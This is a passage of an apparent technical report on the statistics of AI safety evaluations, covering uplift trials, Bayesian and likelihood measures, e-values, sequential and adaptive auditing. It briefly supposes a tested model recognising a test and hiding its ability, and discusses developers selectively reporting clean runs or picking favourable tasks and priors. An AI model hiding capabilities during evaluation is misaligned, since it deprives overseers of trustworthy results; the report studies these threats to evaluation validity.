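Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift when novices answered questions and wrote code instead of doing laboratory work. Their 57 participants attempted eight sets of biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The abstract describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of success rates. The ratio of the success rates, 17% to 5%, is about 3.4. If the baseline success rate were exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise it to 18%, a ratio of 3.6.

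Suppose the danger threshold is an odds ratio of 5. The interval includes values on both sides of 5, so the study does not establish whether the odds ratio is below the threshold. The p-value for the null hypothesis that the odds ratio is 5 or more is roughly 0.23. The study does show that the odds ratio is above 2.

If the threshold were instead a risk ratio of 5, the claim would be close to passing. From a 5% baseline, a risk ratio of 5 means 25% accuracy, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 6.3. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the odds ratio, calculated from the published interval, is also about 6.3. A developer who hadn't fixed the scale in advance could then choose whichever gave the more convenient answer.

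The three measures also disagree about which tasks show the most uplift.

| Task set | Score without models | Score with models | Difference | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 |
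| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The virology questions have the highest ratio, but the task on DNA fragments has the largest difference and odds ratio. On the long design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model. As with success rates, an average across tasks can hide the task with the most uplift.

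The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered all six sets of knowledge questions, alternating between tasks with and without models in a fixed order. What they learned from a model on one task could have helped them on the next task, when they had no model, which would make the measured uplift too small. Adding more questions would also tell researchers little about other novices. The other 47 participants, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on the coding tasks with randomly assigned conditions.

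### Average users and the most capable users

A trial measures average uplift, but a few people may get far more out of a model than the rest. Suppose everyone has a 6% chance of success without a model, and the model raises this to 60% for one person in 20 while doing nothing for the others. The average success rate rises to 8.7%, which is 1.45 times the rate without the model. A large trial could correctly show that the model less than doubles the average success rate, even though it makes those few people 10 times as likely to succeed.

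Hong and colleagues tested whether the models helped some participants more than others in the cell-culture task, the only one of the harder tasks with enough successes. Reasoning ability, experience in biology and experience with AI made no significant difference to how much the models helped. But the intervals were wide, and the data were compatible with the odds ratio being multiplied by up to 2.27 for each standard deviation of reasoning ability.

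People with models also varied greatly in how they used them. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model diagnose a problem with an experiment. Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this comparison can't show what would happen if everyone used the models heavily.

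Researchers can compare the best performers in each group, as Zhang and colleagues did with the top half. This shows whether models raise the upper end of performance, but not how much any one person gained, because the best performers with models might not have been the best without them. A stronger design is to recruit skilled users, or train participants thoroughly, and set a separate threshold for them in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deliberately varying factors such as training, software tools and fine-tuning of the model. Each additional group needs enough people to support its own upper bound.

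### When the models change

Both trials used models from 2025, and both added new models partway through. The laboratory trial added GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The results are therefore an average over several models and provide almost no information about the last ones added. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to keep the model version fixed during a trial. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model is older by the time the study ends.

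Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer mistakes in biology and people are getting better at using them. No published laboratory trial of this size appears to have tested novices with a model from 2026. If newer models raised the success rate by a further factor of 1.5, the upper bound would rise from about 2.3 to about 3.5. Nobody has measured that factor, so 1.5 is only an example.

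Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from scores on standard benchmarks, and running new human trials when the prediction crosses a threshold or as occasional checks. They would fit a regression to earlier trials to predict uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores. This would be much faster than an eight-week study, but there are far too few comparable trials to estimate the weights. The laboratory trial is another reason for caution, because its researchers chose models with high scores on biology benchmarks, yet found no clear uplift in the core tasks. A developer who relies on such a prediction would have to include its uncertainty in the upper bound, which could make the bound too high to support the claim.

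## How do likelihood and Bayesian measures weigh a claim that covers many values?

The tests and bounds in the previous sections limit how often a method leads to a false safety conclusion. A regulator looking at one result may instead want to know how strongly it favours "below the threshold" over "at or above it", or how probable it is that the model is below the threshold.

The likelihood of a value is the probability of the observed data if that value were true. After 100 trials with no successes, a success rate p has a likelihood of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 1 for a rate of zero and 0.366 for a rate of 1%. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, starts from the law of likelihood, the principle that data support whichever of two hypotheses makes them more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. So these 100 trials favour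 a rate of zero over a rate of 1% by a factor of 1/0.366, or 2.7.

The law of likelihood covers only simple hypotheses, which specify a single value. "Below 1%" includes many rates, each with its own likelihood, so an analyst has to reduce these likelihoods to one number by averaging them, taking the highest, or choosing one rate to represent the rest. These methods give widely different results, even for the same 100 clean trials and the same threshold of 1%.

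| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 2.95% | Above what rate would a clean result happen less than 5% of the time? |
| Posterior probability, uniform prior | 64% | How probable is "below 1%" if every rate was equally plausible beforehand? |
| Posterior probability, Jeffreys prior | 84% | How probable is it if rates near 0% and 100% were more plausible beforehand? |
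| Bayes factor, uniform prior | 174 | By what factor should the odds of "below 1%" rise? |
| Ratio of maximised likelihoods | 2.7 | How much better does the best-fitting rate below 1% fit than the best-fitting rate at or above it? |
| Likelihood ratio of 0.5% to 1% | 1.7 | How strongly do the data favour this one safe rate over this one dangerous rate? |
| Severity | 63% | How often would a model at the threshold have succeeded at least once? |

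### Averaging over the rates

Averaging requires a prior, a set of weights showing how plausible each rate was before the trials. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) explains that a prior can come from personal belief, expert judgement or historical data, or can be deliberately vague. Bayes' theorem multiplies each rate's prior weight by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior distribution, and the total weight on rates below 1% is the posterior probability of the safety claim.

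A uniform prior gives every rate from 0% to 100% the same weight. After 100 clean trials, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰¹, or 64%. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, weights each rate in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours rates near 0% and 100%. With this prior, the posterior probability is 84%.

A Bayes factor is the average likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the average likelihood under the other. With the uniform prior, the average likelihood is 0.631 for rates below 1% and 0.0036 for rates of 1% or more, so the Bayes factor is 174 (calculated from unrounded figures). Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the range, so the uniform prior gives the safety claim odds of only 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 174 raises them to 1.76 to 1, which is why the posterior probability is only 64% despite the large Bayes factor.

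With the same Bayes factor, someone who started with even odds and spread belief uniformly within each side would reach a posterior probability of 99.4%. The Jeffreys prior gives a lower Bayes factor, about 80, but a higher posterior probability than the uniform prior, because the claim starts at 6.4% instead of 1%. A Bayes factor is therefore hard to interpret without the prior odds.

The figure of 174 is so high because the dangerous side is averaged over every rate from 1% to 100%, and 100 clean trials practically rule out most of those rates. A model that succeeds half the time, for example, has almost no chance of failing 100 times in a row, so including such rates pulls the average down. If the analyst considers only dangerous rates close to the threshold, the figure is much lower.

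| Dangerous rates considered, all weighted equally | Bayes factor for "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 1% to 100% | 174 |
| 1% to 10% | 16 |
| 1% to 5% | 7.1 |
| 1% to 2% | 2.7 |

A developer could thus strengthen its case by including absurdly dangerous models in the comparison. This matters because safety disputes are usually about models near the threshold.

In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) propose a partial remedy for political scientists weighing evidence for two rival explanations. They calculate one Bayes factor by averaging over the values each hypothesis allows, and a "worst-case" one by giving the rival its best-fitting value. They accept a hypothesis if the averaged factor is at least 20 and the worst-case factor is above 1. For 100 clean trials and a 1% threshold, the factors are 174 and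 1.7, so the safety claim would pass.

It would also pass after only 18 clean trials, which a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce 83% of the time. López and colleagues designed their rule for a threshold of one half, where uniform weights treat the two sides equally, and it doesn't carry over to a threshold near zero. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain that when the null hypothesis is composite, a Bayes factor usually limits misleading results only on average over the prior. It may not limit them at each rate the hypothesis includes, such as one exactly at the threshold.

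### Taking the best-fitting rate on each side

Zhang's alternative needs no prior. It divides the highest likelihood under one hypothesis by the highest under the other. For 100 clean trials, the best-fitting safe rate is zero, with a likelihood of 1. The best-fitting dangerous rate is 1%, with a likelihood of 0.366, so the ratio is 2.7.

Zhang derives the method from two axioms. If every value in one hypothesis has a higher likelihood than every value in another, the data support the first over the second. If the data support a narrow hypothesis over a rival, they also support any broader hypothesis that includes the narrow one over that rival. Together, these axioms imply that the data support whichever hypothesis contains the best-fitting value. They don't imply that the ratio measures the strength of that support. Zhang adds that assumption because it seems natural.

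The ratio of maximised likelihoods is much lower than the Bayes factor of 174, mainly because the Bayes factor averages over all the dangerous rates, including those that fit badly, while maximising uses only 1%, the dangerous rate that is hardest to rule out. This makes maximising the more cautious choice for a safety claim. But maximising also favours the safe side, because it judges "below 1%" entirely by a rate of zero, even if the developer doubts that the model never succeeds.

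With no successes, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 divided by the p-value, so a ratio of 20 corresponds to the 5% level and requires 299 clean trials. The statistician Richard Royall suggested calling a ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence, which requires 207 clean trials, and a ratio of 32 strong evidence, which requires 345.

The method also works for comparing groups. Zhang applies it to a trial in which 94.3% of 88 children with a kidney cancer responded to chemotherapy and 90.8% of 76 responded to radiation. The data favour "chemotherapy is at most 10 percentage points worse" by a factor of 138, but "chemotherapy is better" by a factor of only 1.4. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI models and 5 of 76 without. The factor there is about 2.8 for "uplift below 2", 8 for "below 3" and 41 for "below 5". Only the last is strong evidence on Royall's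 scale. This agrees well with the tests in the previous section.

*Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) raises the practical objection that analysts can't multiply these ratios across studies. Suppose one team sees no successes in 100 trials and another sees two. Their ratios are 2.7 in favour of "below 1%" and 1.5 against it, so multiplying them gives about 1.8 in favour. But two successes in 200 trials is a rate of exactly 1%, and the pooled data favour neither side. Multiplying fails because each team used a different best-fitting rate, although the model has only one true rate. To combine studies using these ratios, analysts need the original counts. E-values, which the next section covers, extend likelihood ratios to composite hypotheses in a way that allows multiplication.

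### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data can agree with a claim without being good evidence for it. By her definition, as given in *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026), a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and it would probably have failed the test had it been false. The severity of the test is the probability of a result that fits the claim worse than the actual one, if the claim is false.

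If "below 1%" is false, the true rate is 1% or more. When a model has no successes in 100 trials, a result that fits the claim worse is one with at least one success. The probability of such a result is lowest when the rate is exactly 1%, so the severity is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model at the threshold would have no successes 37% of the time, so the claim hasn't passed a severe test. The severity is higher for weaker claims, at 87% for "below 2%" and 95% for "below 3%".

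Mayo applies the same idea to findings of "no significant difference". As *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) presents it, a moderate p-value is evidence that an effect is absent only if the test would probably have given a smaller p-value had the effect existed. A small uplift trial does not meet this requirement.

In these examples, severity is 1 minus the p-value for the reversed null hypothesis. Severity therefore adds little to an upper confidence bound, except that it encourages testers to report how well the data support several thresholds instead of one.

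The data scientist Corey Yanofsky objects in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) that in the examples Mayo works through, severity equals a Bayesian posterior probability under a standard default prior. Similarly, the severity of 63% here is almost the same as the 64% posterior probability from the uniform prior, and it exactly matches the result of a prior that weights each rate by 1/(1 − p). But severity describes how often a test would expose a false claim, while a posterior probability describes how probable the claim is.

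Yanofsky also constructed a study with early stopping in which severity could fail to settle on the true value no matter how much information accumulated. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) says the idea of severity sounds reasonable but objects that it had not affected statistical theory or practice.

An advantage of severity is that it depends on everything the testers did. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that, in Mayo's account, a critic must audit the whole testing process, including any unreported parts. Suppose a developer runs five sets of 100 trials and publishes only a clean one. A model with a 1% rate would produce at least one clean set 90% of the time, so the severity of "below 1%" drops from 63% to 10%. The Bayes factor for the published set is still 174 unless the analyst models how the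 developer chose it.

### Choosing one rate to represent each side

Kaur reduces each side to a single rate. If the dangerous rate is d and the safe rate is s, then n clean trials favour the safe rate by a factor of

[(1 − s)/(1 − d)]ⁿ.

Kaur usually sets s to half of d, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For d = 1% and s = 0.5%, 100 clean trials give a factor of 1.7. Each time the dangerous rate halves, the number of clean trials needed for a given factor roughly doubles.

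| Factor in favour of the safe rate | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur chooses the factor by multiplying the prior odds of danger by how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If the prior odds are even and release is 100 times worse, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100.

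No feasible test, then, could be informative if the dangerous rate is below a certain cutoff. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials and require only a factor of 2, the cutoff is about 0.0014%, or one success in 72,000 attempts. For rarer dangers, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 trials suits short prompts that a computer can score. If each trial occupies an AI agent for hours and testers can run only 1,000, the same formula gives a cutoff of 0.14%.

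### One harmful output against a clean sheet

Kaur also compares finding no harmful outputs with finding one, in each case from 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test suite. The safe rate is again half the dangerous rate.

| Dangerous rate | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Favours safe by 13.7 | Favours safe by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | Favours safe by 3.7 | Favours safe by 1.8 |
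| 0.1% | Favours safe by 1.3 | Favours dangerous by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Favours safe by 1.03 | Favours dangerous by 1.95 |

One harmful output and a test with no harmful outputs are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate the harmful output is stronger evidence, and the reverse is true above it. Kaur takes this as a reply to critics who consider benchmarks nearly worthless.

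The reply is weaker than it looks, because once the dangerous rate is above about 0.27%, even a single harmful output favours safety, since a dangerous model would have produced more. The dangerous rate must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a single harmful output to count as evidence of danger and still be outweighed by a result with no harmful outputs. The rate at which the two results carry equal weight also depends on the choice of safe rate. If the safe rate is a tenth of the dangerous one, they carry equal weight at about 0.25% instead of 0.13%.

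### Why attack success is a poor measure of a test

Kaur extends the formula to red teaming, in which skilled people or automated systems try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a dangerous model with probability q₁ and against an acceptable one with probability q₀. A failed campaign then favours the claim that the model is acceptable by a factor of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁).

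If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign gives a factor of 9. A passive benchmark comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it. If q₁ is still 90% but q₀ is 85%, a failed campaign gives a factor of only 1.5, and five give 7.6. If both are 90%, a failure is no evidence either way. Judging a red team's method therefore requires knowing not just how often it succeeds against dangerous models, but how much more often it succeeds against them than against acceptable ones, which Kaur calls discrimination.

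These percentages are illustrative. To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. Estimating q₀ is harder still, though a cautious upper limit on it gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence. The result will be too favourable if the tested model recognises the test and hides its ability and the control does not.

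A positive control is itself a single value standing in for a range. If the control is far above the danger threshold, a method might succeed on it 90% of the time but only 30% of the time on a model just above the threshold. With q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign would then favour "acceptable" over "just above the threshold" by a factor of 1.3, instead of the 9 calculated from the control. Testers would learn more from a control close to the threshold.

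### The audit of eight test suites

Most of the eight public suites that Kaur audited are large enough for a clean result to support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%. They are much less able to show that one model is safer than another. Kaur simulated tests of two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. The probability of detecting the difference, called the test's power, ranged from 14.9% with XSTest's 250 prompts to 59.3% with SafetyBench's 2,100 questions, and was 22.6% with AdvBench. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. When the harm rates were 8% and 4%, half of the suites had enough power.

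For rarer harms, even a test with no harmful outputs is weak evidence. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT suite 73% of the time, and on AdvBench 59% of the time.

The harm rates in this audit are assumptions. The audit shows what tests of a given size can establish, but not whether a model that refuses a harmful request is able to fulfil it.

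### How much depends on the two rates

A threshold claim doesn't specify a safe rate, so the analyst has to choose one. This choice strongly affects how many clean trials are needed to favor the safe rate over a dangerous rate of 1% by a factor of 20.

| Rate that represents "safe" | Clean trials needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 332 |
| 0.5% | 595 |
| 0.9% | 2,968 |

The number of trials needed grows without limit as the safe rate approaches 1%, because no feasible test can distinguish 0.9999% from 1%. The exact test uses 299 trials to limit false safety conclusions, the same number the likelihood comparison needs if the safe rate is zero. The 595 trials instead measure how strongly a clean result favours one particular safe rate over 1%.

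Relying on 595 clean trials would also be a poor plan, because a model with a true rate of 0.5%, which the plan counts as safe, would have no successes in 595 trials only 5% of the time. Each success cancels the evidence from about 138 failures. For such a model, the evidence, averaged on a logarithmic scale, reaches a factor of 20 after about 1,900 trials, close to the 1,941 that give the exact test an 82% chance of clearing the same model. If the safe rate is instead set at zero, a single success rules that rate out completely, even though a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is well below the threshold.

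A likelihood ratio for two rates can't represent the whole threshold claim, but it is a useful summary if testers state both rates and explain why they chose them.

### Should a safety claim depend on a prior?

The argument for priors is that the decision depends on the probability of danger. If a false safety conclusion is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should conclude "safe" only when that probability is below 1%, and no p-value or confidence bound gives it. More generally, Ritmeester (2026) argues in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* that an error rate describes a procedure over many uses, so following the procedure isn't necessarily rational in a particular case, where the right choice also depends on base rates and prior beliefs.

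Developers also have evidence from outside the trials, such as an earlier model's success rate or results on easier tasks, that can make a low rate more or less plausible. Stating a prior is a way to include this evidence openly. Someone who refuses to state one will probably still use the evidence when deciding, but others will find that use harder to challenge.

Critics reply that nobody knows the right prior. Machete calls finding one "an elusive exercise" and argues that the proportion of true hypotheses in a field, which some statisticians use as a prior, is impossible to compute in practice. Choosing a prior is harder still for AI models, because each new model may be more capable than those in the historical data. A developer also has a financial reason to choose a favourable prior.

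*Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of the book of that name by Mayo and Aris Spanos, argues in reply that the complaint about prior probabilities doesn't apply to Bayes factors. This is true of the prior odds between the two hypotheses, which a Bayes factor leaves out. But a composite hypothesis also needs a prior over the rates within it, and for 100 clean trials, changing only that prior moved the Bayes factor from 2.7 to 174.

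Vague priors don't remove the choice either. Chugg and colleagues point out that a prior that is uniform on one scale may not be uniform on another. For example, giving equal weight to each tenfold range of success rates from one in a million to 100% seems as neutral as giving equal weight to all success rates. The first prior gives "below 1%" a probability of 67% before any trials and 97.5% after 100 trials without a success, while the second gives it 1% and 64%.

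Ritmeester's method needs less prior information. It turns a passed test into a Bayes factor by dividing the test's power by its error rate. In the 299-trial test, a model with a 0.1% success rate passes 74% of the time and a model at the 1% threshold passes 5% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 15. If safe models have a rate of 0.5%, the factor is only 4.5. These factors are minimums for any prior over the dangerous rates, because models above the threshold pass less often than models at it. The analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each safe rate and choose the prior odds.

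Another option is to calculate the posterior probability under each prior in a set and report the range. Ritmeester describes this as robust Bayesian analysis.

| Prior | "Below 1%" before any trials | After 100 clean trials | After 500 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 1% | 64% | 99.3% |
| Jeffreys | 6.4% | 84% | 99.8% |
| Equal weight per tenfold range, from one in a million | 67% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |
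| Even odds, each side uniform | 50% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| Even odds, dangerous rates only from 1% to 2% | 50% | 73% | 99.4% |
| 10% chance of safety, dangerous rates only from 1% to 2% | 10% | 23% | 94% |

After 100 clean trials, the posterior probability of the claim ranges from 23% to 99.4%, so it depends more on the prior than on the data. After 500, it is at least 94% under every prior in the table. If the consequences of a wrong decision justify requiring 99%, 500 trials are still too few under the most sceptical prior, which would require 675 clean trials. If a developer reports this range, readers can see whether the result depends mainly on the trials or on the assumptions.

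The range still depends on which priors the analyst includes. Someone who puts all their probability for dangerous success rates at exactly 1%, and all their probability for safe rates just below it, will barely change their mind even after many trials. A developer could also leave out every sceptical prior. Someone independent of the developer should therefore choose the set of priors before the trials begin, as with the threshold.

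## What changes when testers look repeatedly or make several claims at once?

The 299-trial test from earlier assumes that testers fix the number of trials before they start. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 1%, and the testers see one success in 299 trials, so they continue to 473, where the exact test allows one success. Each test alone would clear this model about 5% of the time, but having two chances to pass raises the probability of a false safety conclusion to 7.6%. If the testers check after every trial, up to 1,000 trials, it rises to about 12%. With no limit on trials, they would eventually clear any model at the threshold. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) discusses this danger of peeking at p-values.

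Other simulations found higher error rates. In a simulated two-group study with 100 looks at the data, Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found that stopping at the first p-value below 5% produced false positives 37.6% of the time. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) simulated a looser rule, which declares an event rare once its running average falls below a limit. When the true rate was 1% and the limit was 0.5%, the rule falsely declared the event rare 78.6% of the time. This mistake is easy to make with rare events, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 74% chance of failing all of its first 30 trials.

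The package described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends evaluations of language models early. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before checking whether to stop. The resulting delay is meant to reduce false safety conclusions, but the factor of five is a default setting and doesn't by itself cap their rate.

### Wald's sequential test

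The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 designed for checking the results after every observation. It compares two specific success rates, for example a dangerous rate of 1% and a safe rate of 0.1%. Testers start with a likelihood ratio of 1 and update it after each trial. A failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because failures are slightly more likely at the safe rate. A success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

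The testers conclude "safe" if the ratio reaches an upper limit and "dangerous" if it falls to a lower one. Wald set these limits at roughly (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the tolerated chance of clearing a model that succeeds in 1% of trials and β is the tolerated chance of failing one that succeeds in 0.1%. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. The testers would then declare a model safe after 307 trials without a success, or dangerous as soon as it succeeded in any of the first 83.

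The lower limit saves trials on models that are doing badly. Without it, models that would have failed can continue and may pass, so testers have to raise the upper limit from 16 to 1/α, or 20, to keep the chance of a false safety conclusion at or below 5%. They can then give up at any time, since doing so only removes chances to pass. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), Wald's test without a lower limit is equivalent to a test based on e-values.

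### Evidence as winnings in a bet

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. Its expected value is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues explain it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, reinvesting everything each round.

Here the null hypothesis is "the rate is at least 1%", and the gambler can use the same factors as Wald's test. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99 and each success by 0.1. If the true rate is p, the expected factor per trial is

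(1 − p) × 0.999/0.99 + p × 0.1 = 1.0091 − 0.9091p.

The expected factor is 1 when p is 1%, and it falls as p rises, to 0.991 at 2% and 0.964 at 5%. The bet is fair at the threshold and unfavourable at every higher rate, so one bet covers the whole composite null hypothesis that p is 1% or more. If p is really 0.1%, the expected factor is 1.008 and the stake tends to grow.

When a model is exactly at the threshold, the game is fair, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and expect to end with more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game under any stopping rule. This result is known as Ville's inequality. It means that testers who wait for the e-value to reach 20 before concluding "below 1%" have at most a 5% chance of reaching that conclusion wrongly, however often they look. In Patra and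 Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure gave false positives 2.2% of the time.

With no successes, the stake reaches $20 after 332 trials, while the fixed test needs 299. Each success cuts the stake to a tenth of its value, and recovering that loss takes about 254 more failures.

| Successes seen | Fixed test planned to allow that many | E-value of 20, alternative 0.1% | E-value of 20, alternative 0.5% |
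|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 trials | 332 trials | 595 trials |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 872 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,609 | 1,288 |
| 12 | 1,941 | 3,397 | 2,258 |

The e-value needs more trials than the fixed test in every row, but testers using the fixed test must choose their row in advance. With e-values, they can keep testing until the evidence is strong enough. If the model's true rate is 0.1%, the e-value computed with the 0.1% alternative reaches 20 after about 445 trials on average.

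The rate used as the alternative affects how quickly evidence accumulates, but any alternative below 1% keeps the error rate at or below 5%. The bet based on 0.1% tends to lose money if the true rate is above about 0.39%, so a model at 0.5% may never pass, although it is well below the threshold. Testers can hedge by splitting the stake. If they put half on each alternative in the table, a clean run takes 387 trials to pass.

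Testing in sequence saves trials when a model turns out safer than expected. The fixed test needs 2,546 trials to have a 90% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 0.5%. A sequential test with a bet based on 0.5% would take about 1,940 trials on average for that model, and about 690 if its true rate were 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that sequential testing saves up to 40% of trials.

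Testers can multiply e-values from separate studies, but not the ratios of maximised likelihoods in the last section. The two teams in that section saw zero and two successes in 100 trials each. With the 0.1% alternative, their e-values are 2.5 and 0.024, which multiply to 0.06. Pooling the 200 trials gives the same figure, because both teams used the same alternative.

A low e-value doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Chugg and colleagues note that a gambler who never risks anything stays at $1 whatever the truth. Here, two successes in the first ten trials would cut the stake to about one cent. The reciprocal, 93, is an e-value against the claim that the rate is at most 0.1%. Showing that the rate is above 1% requires a different bet.

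The trials need not be identical. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that the event has at least a given probability at every step, conditional on everything that came before. This condition fails if testers repeat a task the model has already failed many times. The chance of success on that task may be far below 1% even if the average over all tasks is above 1%, so the stake would grow without good evidence about the average. A developer could exploit this by choosing tasks that the model finds hard. For a claim about average success, testers should draw a new task at random for each bet.

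### Auditing with tests chosen along the way

Red teams and auditors usually follow up whatever looks weak and stop when they have seen enough, rather than drawing tasks at random. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what such an audit can establish about reliability. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold.

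The audit tests two null hypotheses side by side. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, and the auditor's null is that the auditor's way of choosing tests will settle on a failure mode within m tests. In each round, the auditor picks a suspicious subgroup, draws a test from it and bets on the result. The audit stops when the e-value against either null exceeds 20. The two nulls can't both be true, so the chance of a false rejection is at most 5% across both tests, without any correction for testing two hypotheses.

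The simplest bet assumes a fixed failure rate. A better one re-estimates that rate after every result, and the strongest version also spreads the stake over many possible starting points, so that a slow start to the search doesn't use up the whole stake. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its error rate before test m, because until then an auditor who will find a failure mode can look exactly like one who won't.

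The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85% accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy was 25% to 40% in chemistry and at least 85% in biology and physics. An automated auditor could check up to 250 answers. After each one, it retrained a small neural network to predict where the system was weak. Across 100 repetitions of each setting, the strongest version of the bet found failure modes most often. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup from the start needed only 15 to 25 answers. When there was no failure mode, no method reported one.

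In the second experiment, the auditor tested a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model's output matched human annotations on 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but on only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor could check at most 400 comparisons, and it learned to sample weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84. The strongest version again had the highest power, except for an auditor given the list of weak categories in advance.

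Testing for rare dangerous successes requires larger samples than these. If accuracy should be 85% and is really 35%, a bet on 35% grows by a factor of 4.3 with each wrong answer, so it can reach 20 quickly. But showing that a success rate is below 1% takes hundreds of trials.

A system passes such an audit when the auditor's null is rejected, which shows only that the auditor did not settle permanently on failing subgroups. An auditor who found one failing subgroup but kept testing good ones too could therefore pass the system. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems with failure modes because they didn't find them. Zhou and colleagues show that a growing budget lets the audit certify the whole system only if the auditor is sure to eventually find a failure mode when one exists.

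### One claim about five domains

Many developers test for several dangers at once. Suppose a developer tests a model in five risk domains and claims that it is below the threshold in all of them only if it passes every test. If each test has a 5% error rate, the developer doesn't need to correct for running several tests. When the claim is false, the model is at or above the threshold in at least one domain. It passes that domain's test at most 5% of the time, so the developer makes the false claim at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and it works even if the five results are related.

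Requiring every test to pass lowers power. Five independent tests with 80% power each all pass only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) also conclude that the error rate of such tests needs no adjustment but their power does. They studied product experiments at Spotify, where a change must not make any of several "guardrail" measures much worse. With five domains, 96% power in each guarantees at least 80% overall. If the model's true rate is 0.1% in every domain and the threshold is 1%, all five domains pass 22% of the time with 299 trials each, 65% with 473, and 88% with 628.

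Correcting the wrong kind of test can make matters worse. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated the release of an updated model that was slightly too weak on one "slice", such as a language or type of customer. They compared three rules, using 512 examples per slice.

| Release the update if... | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
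|---|---|---|---|
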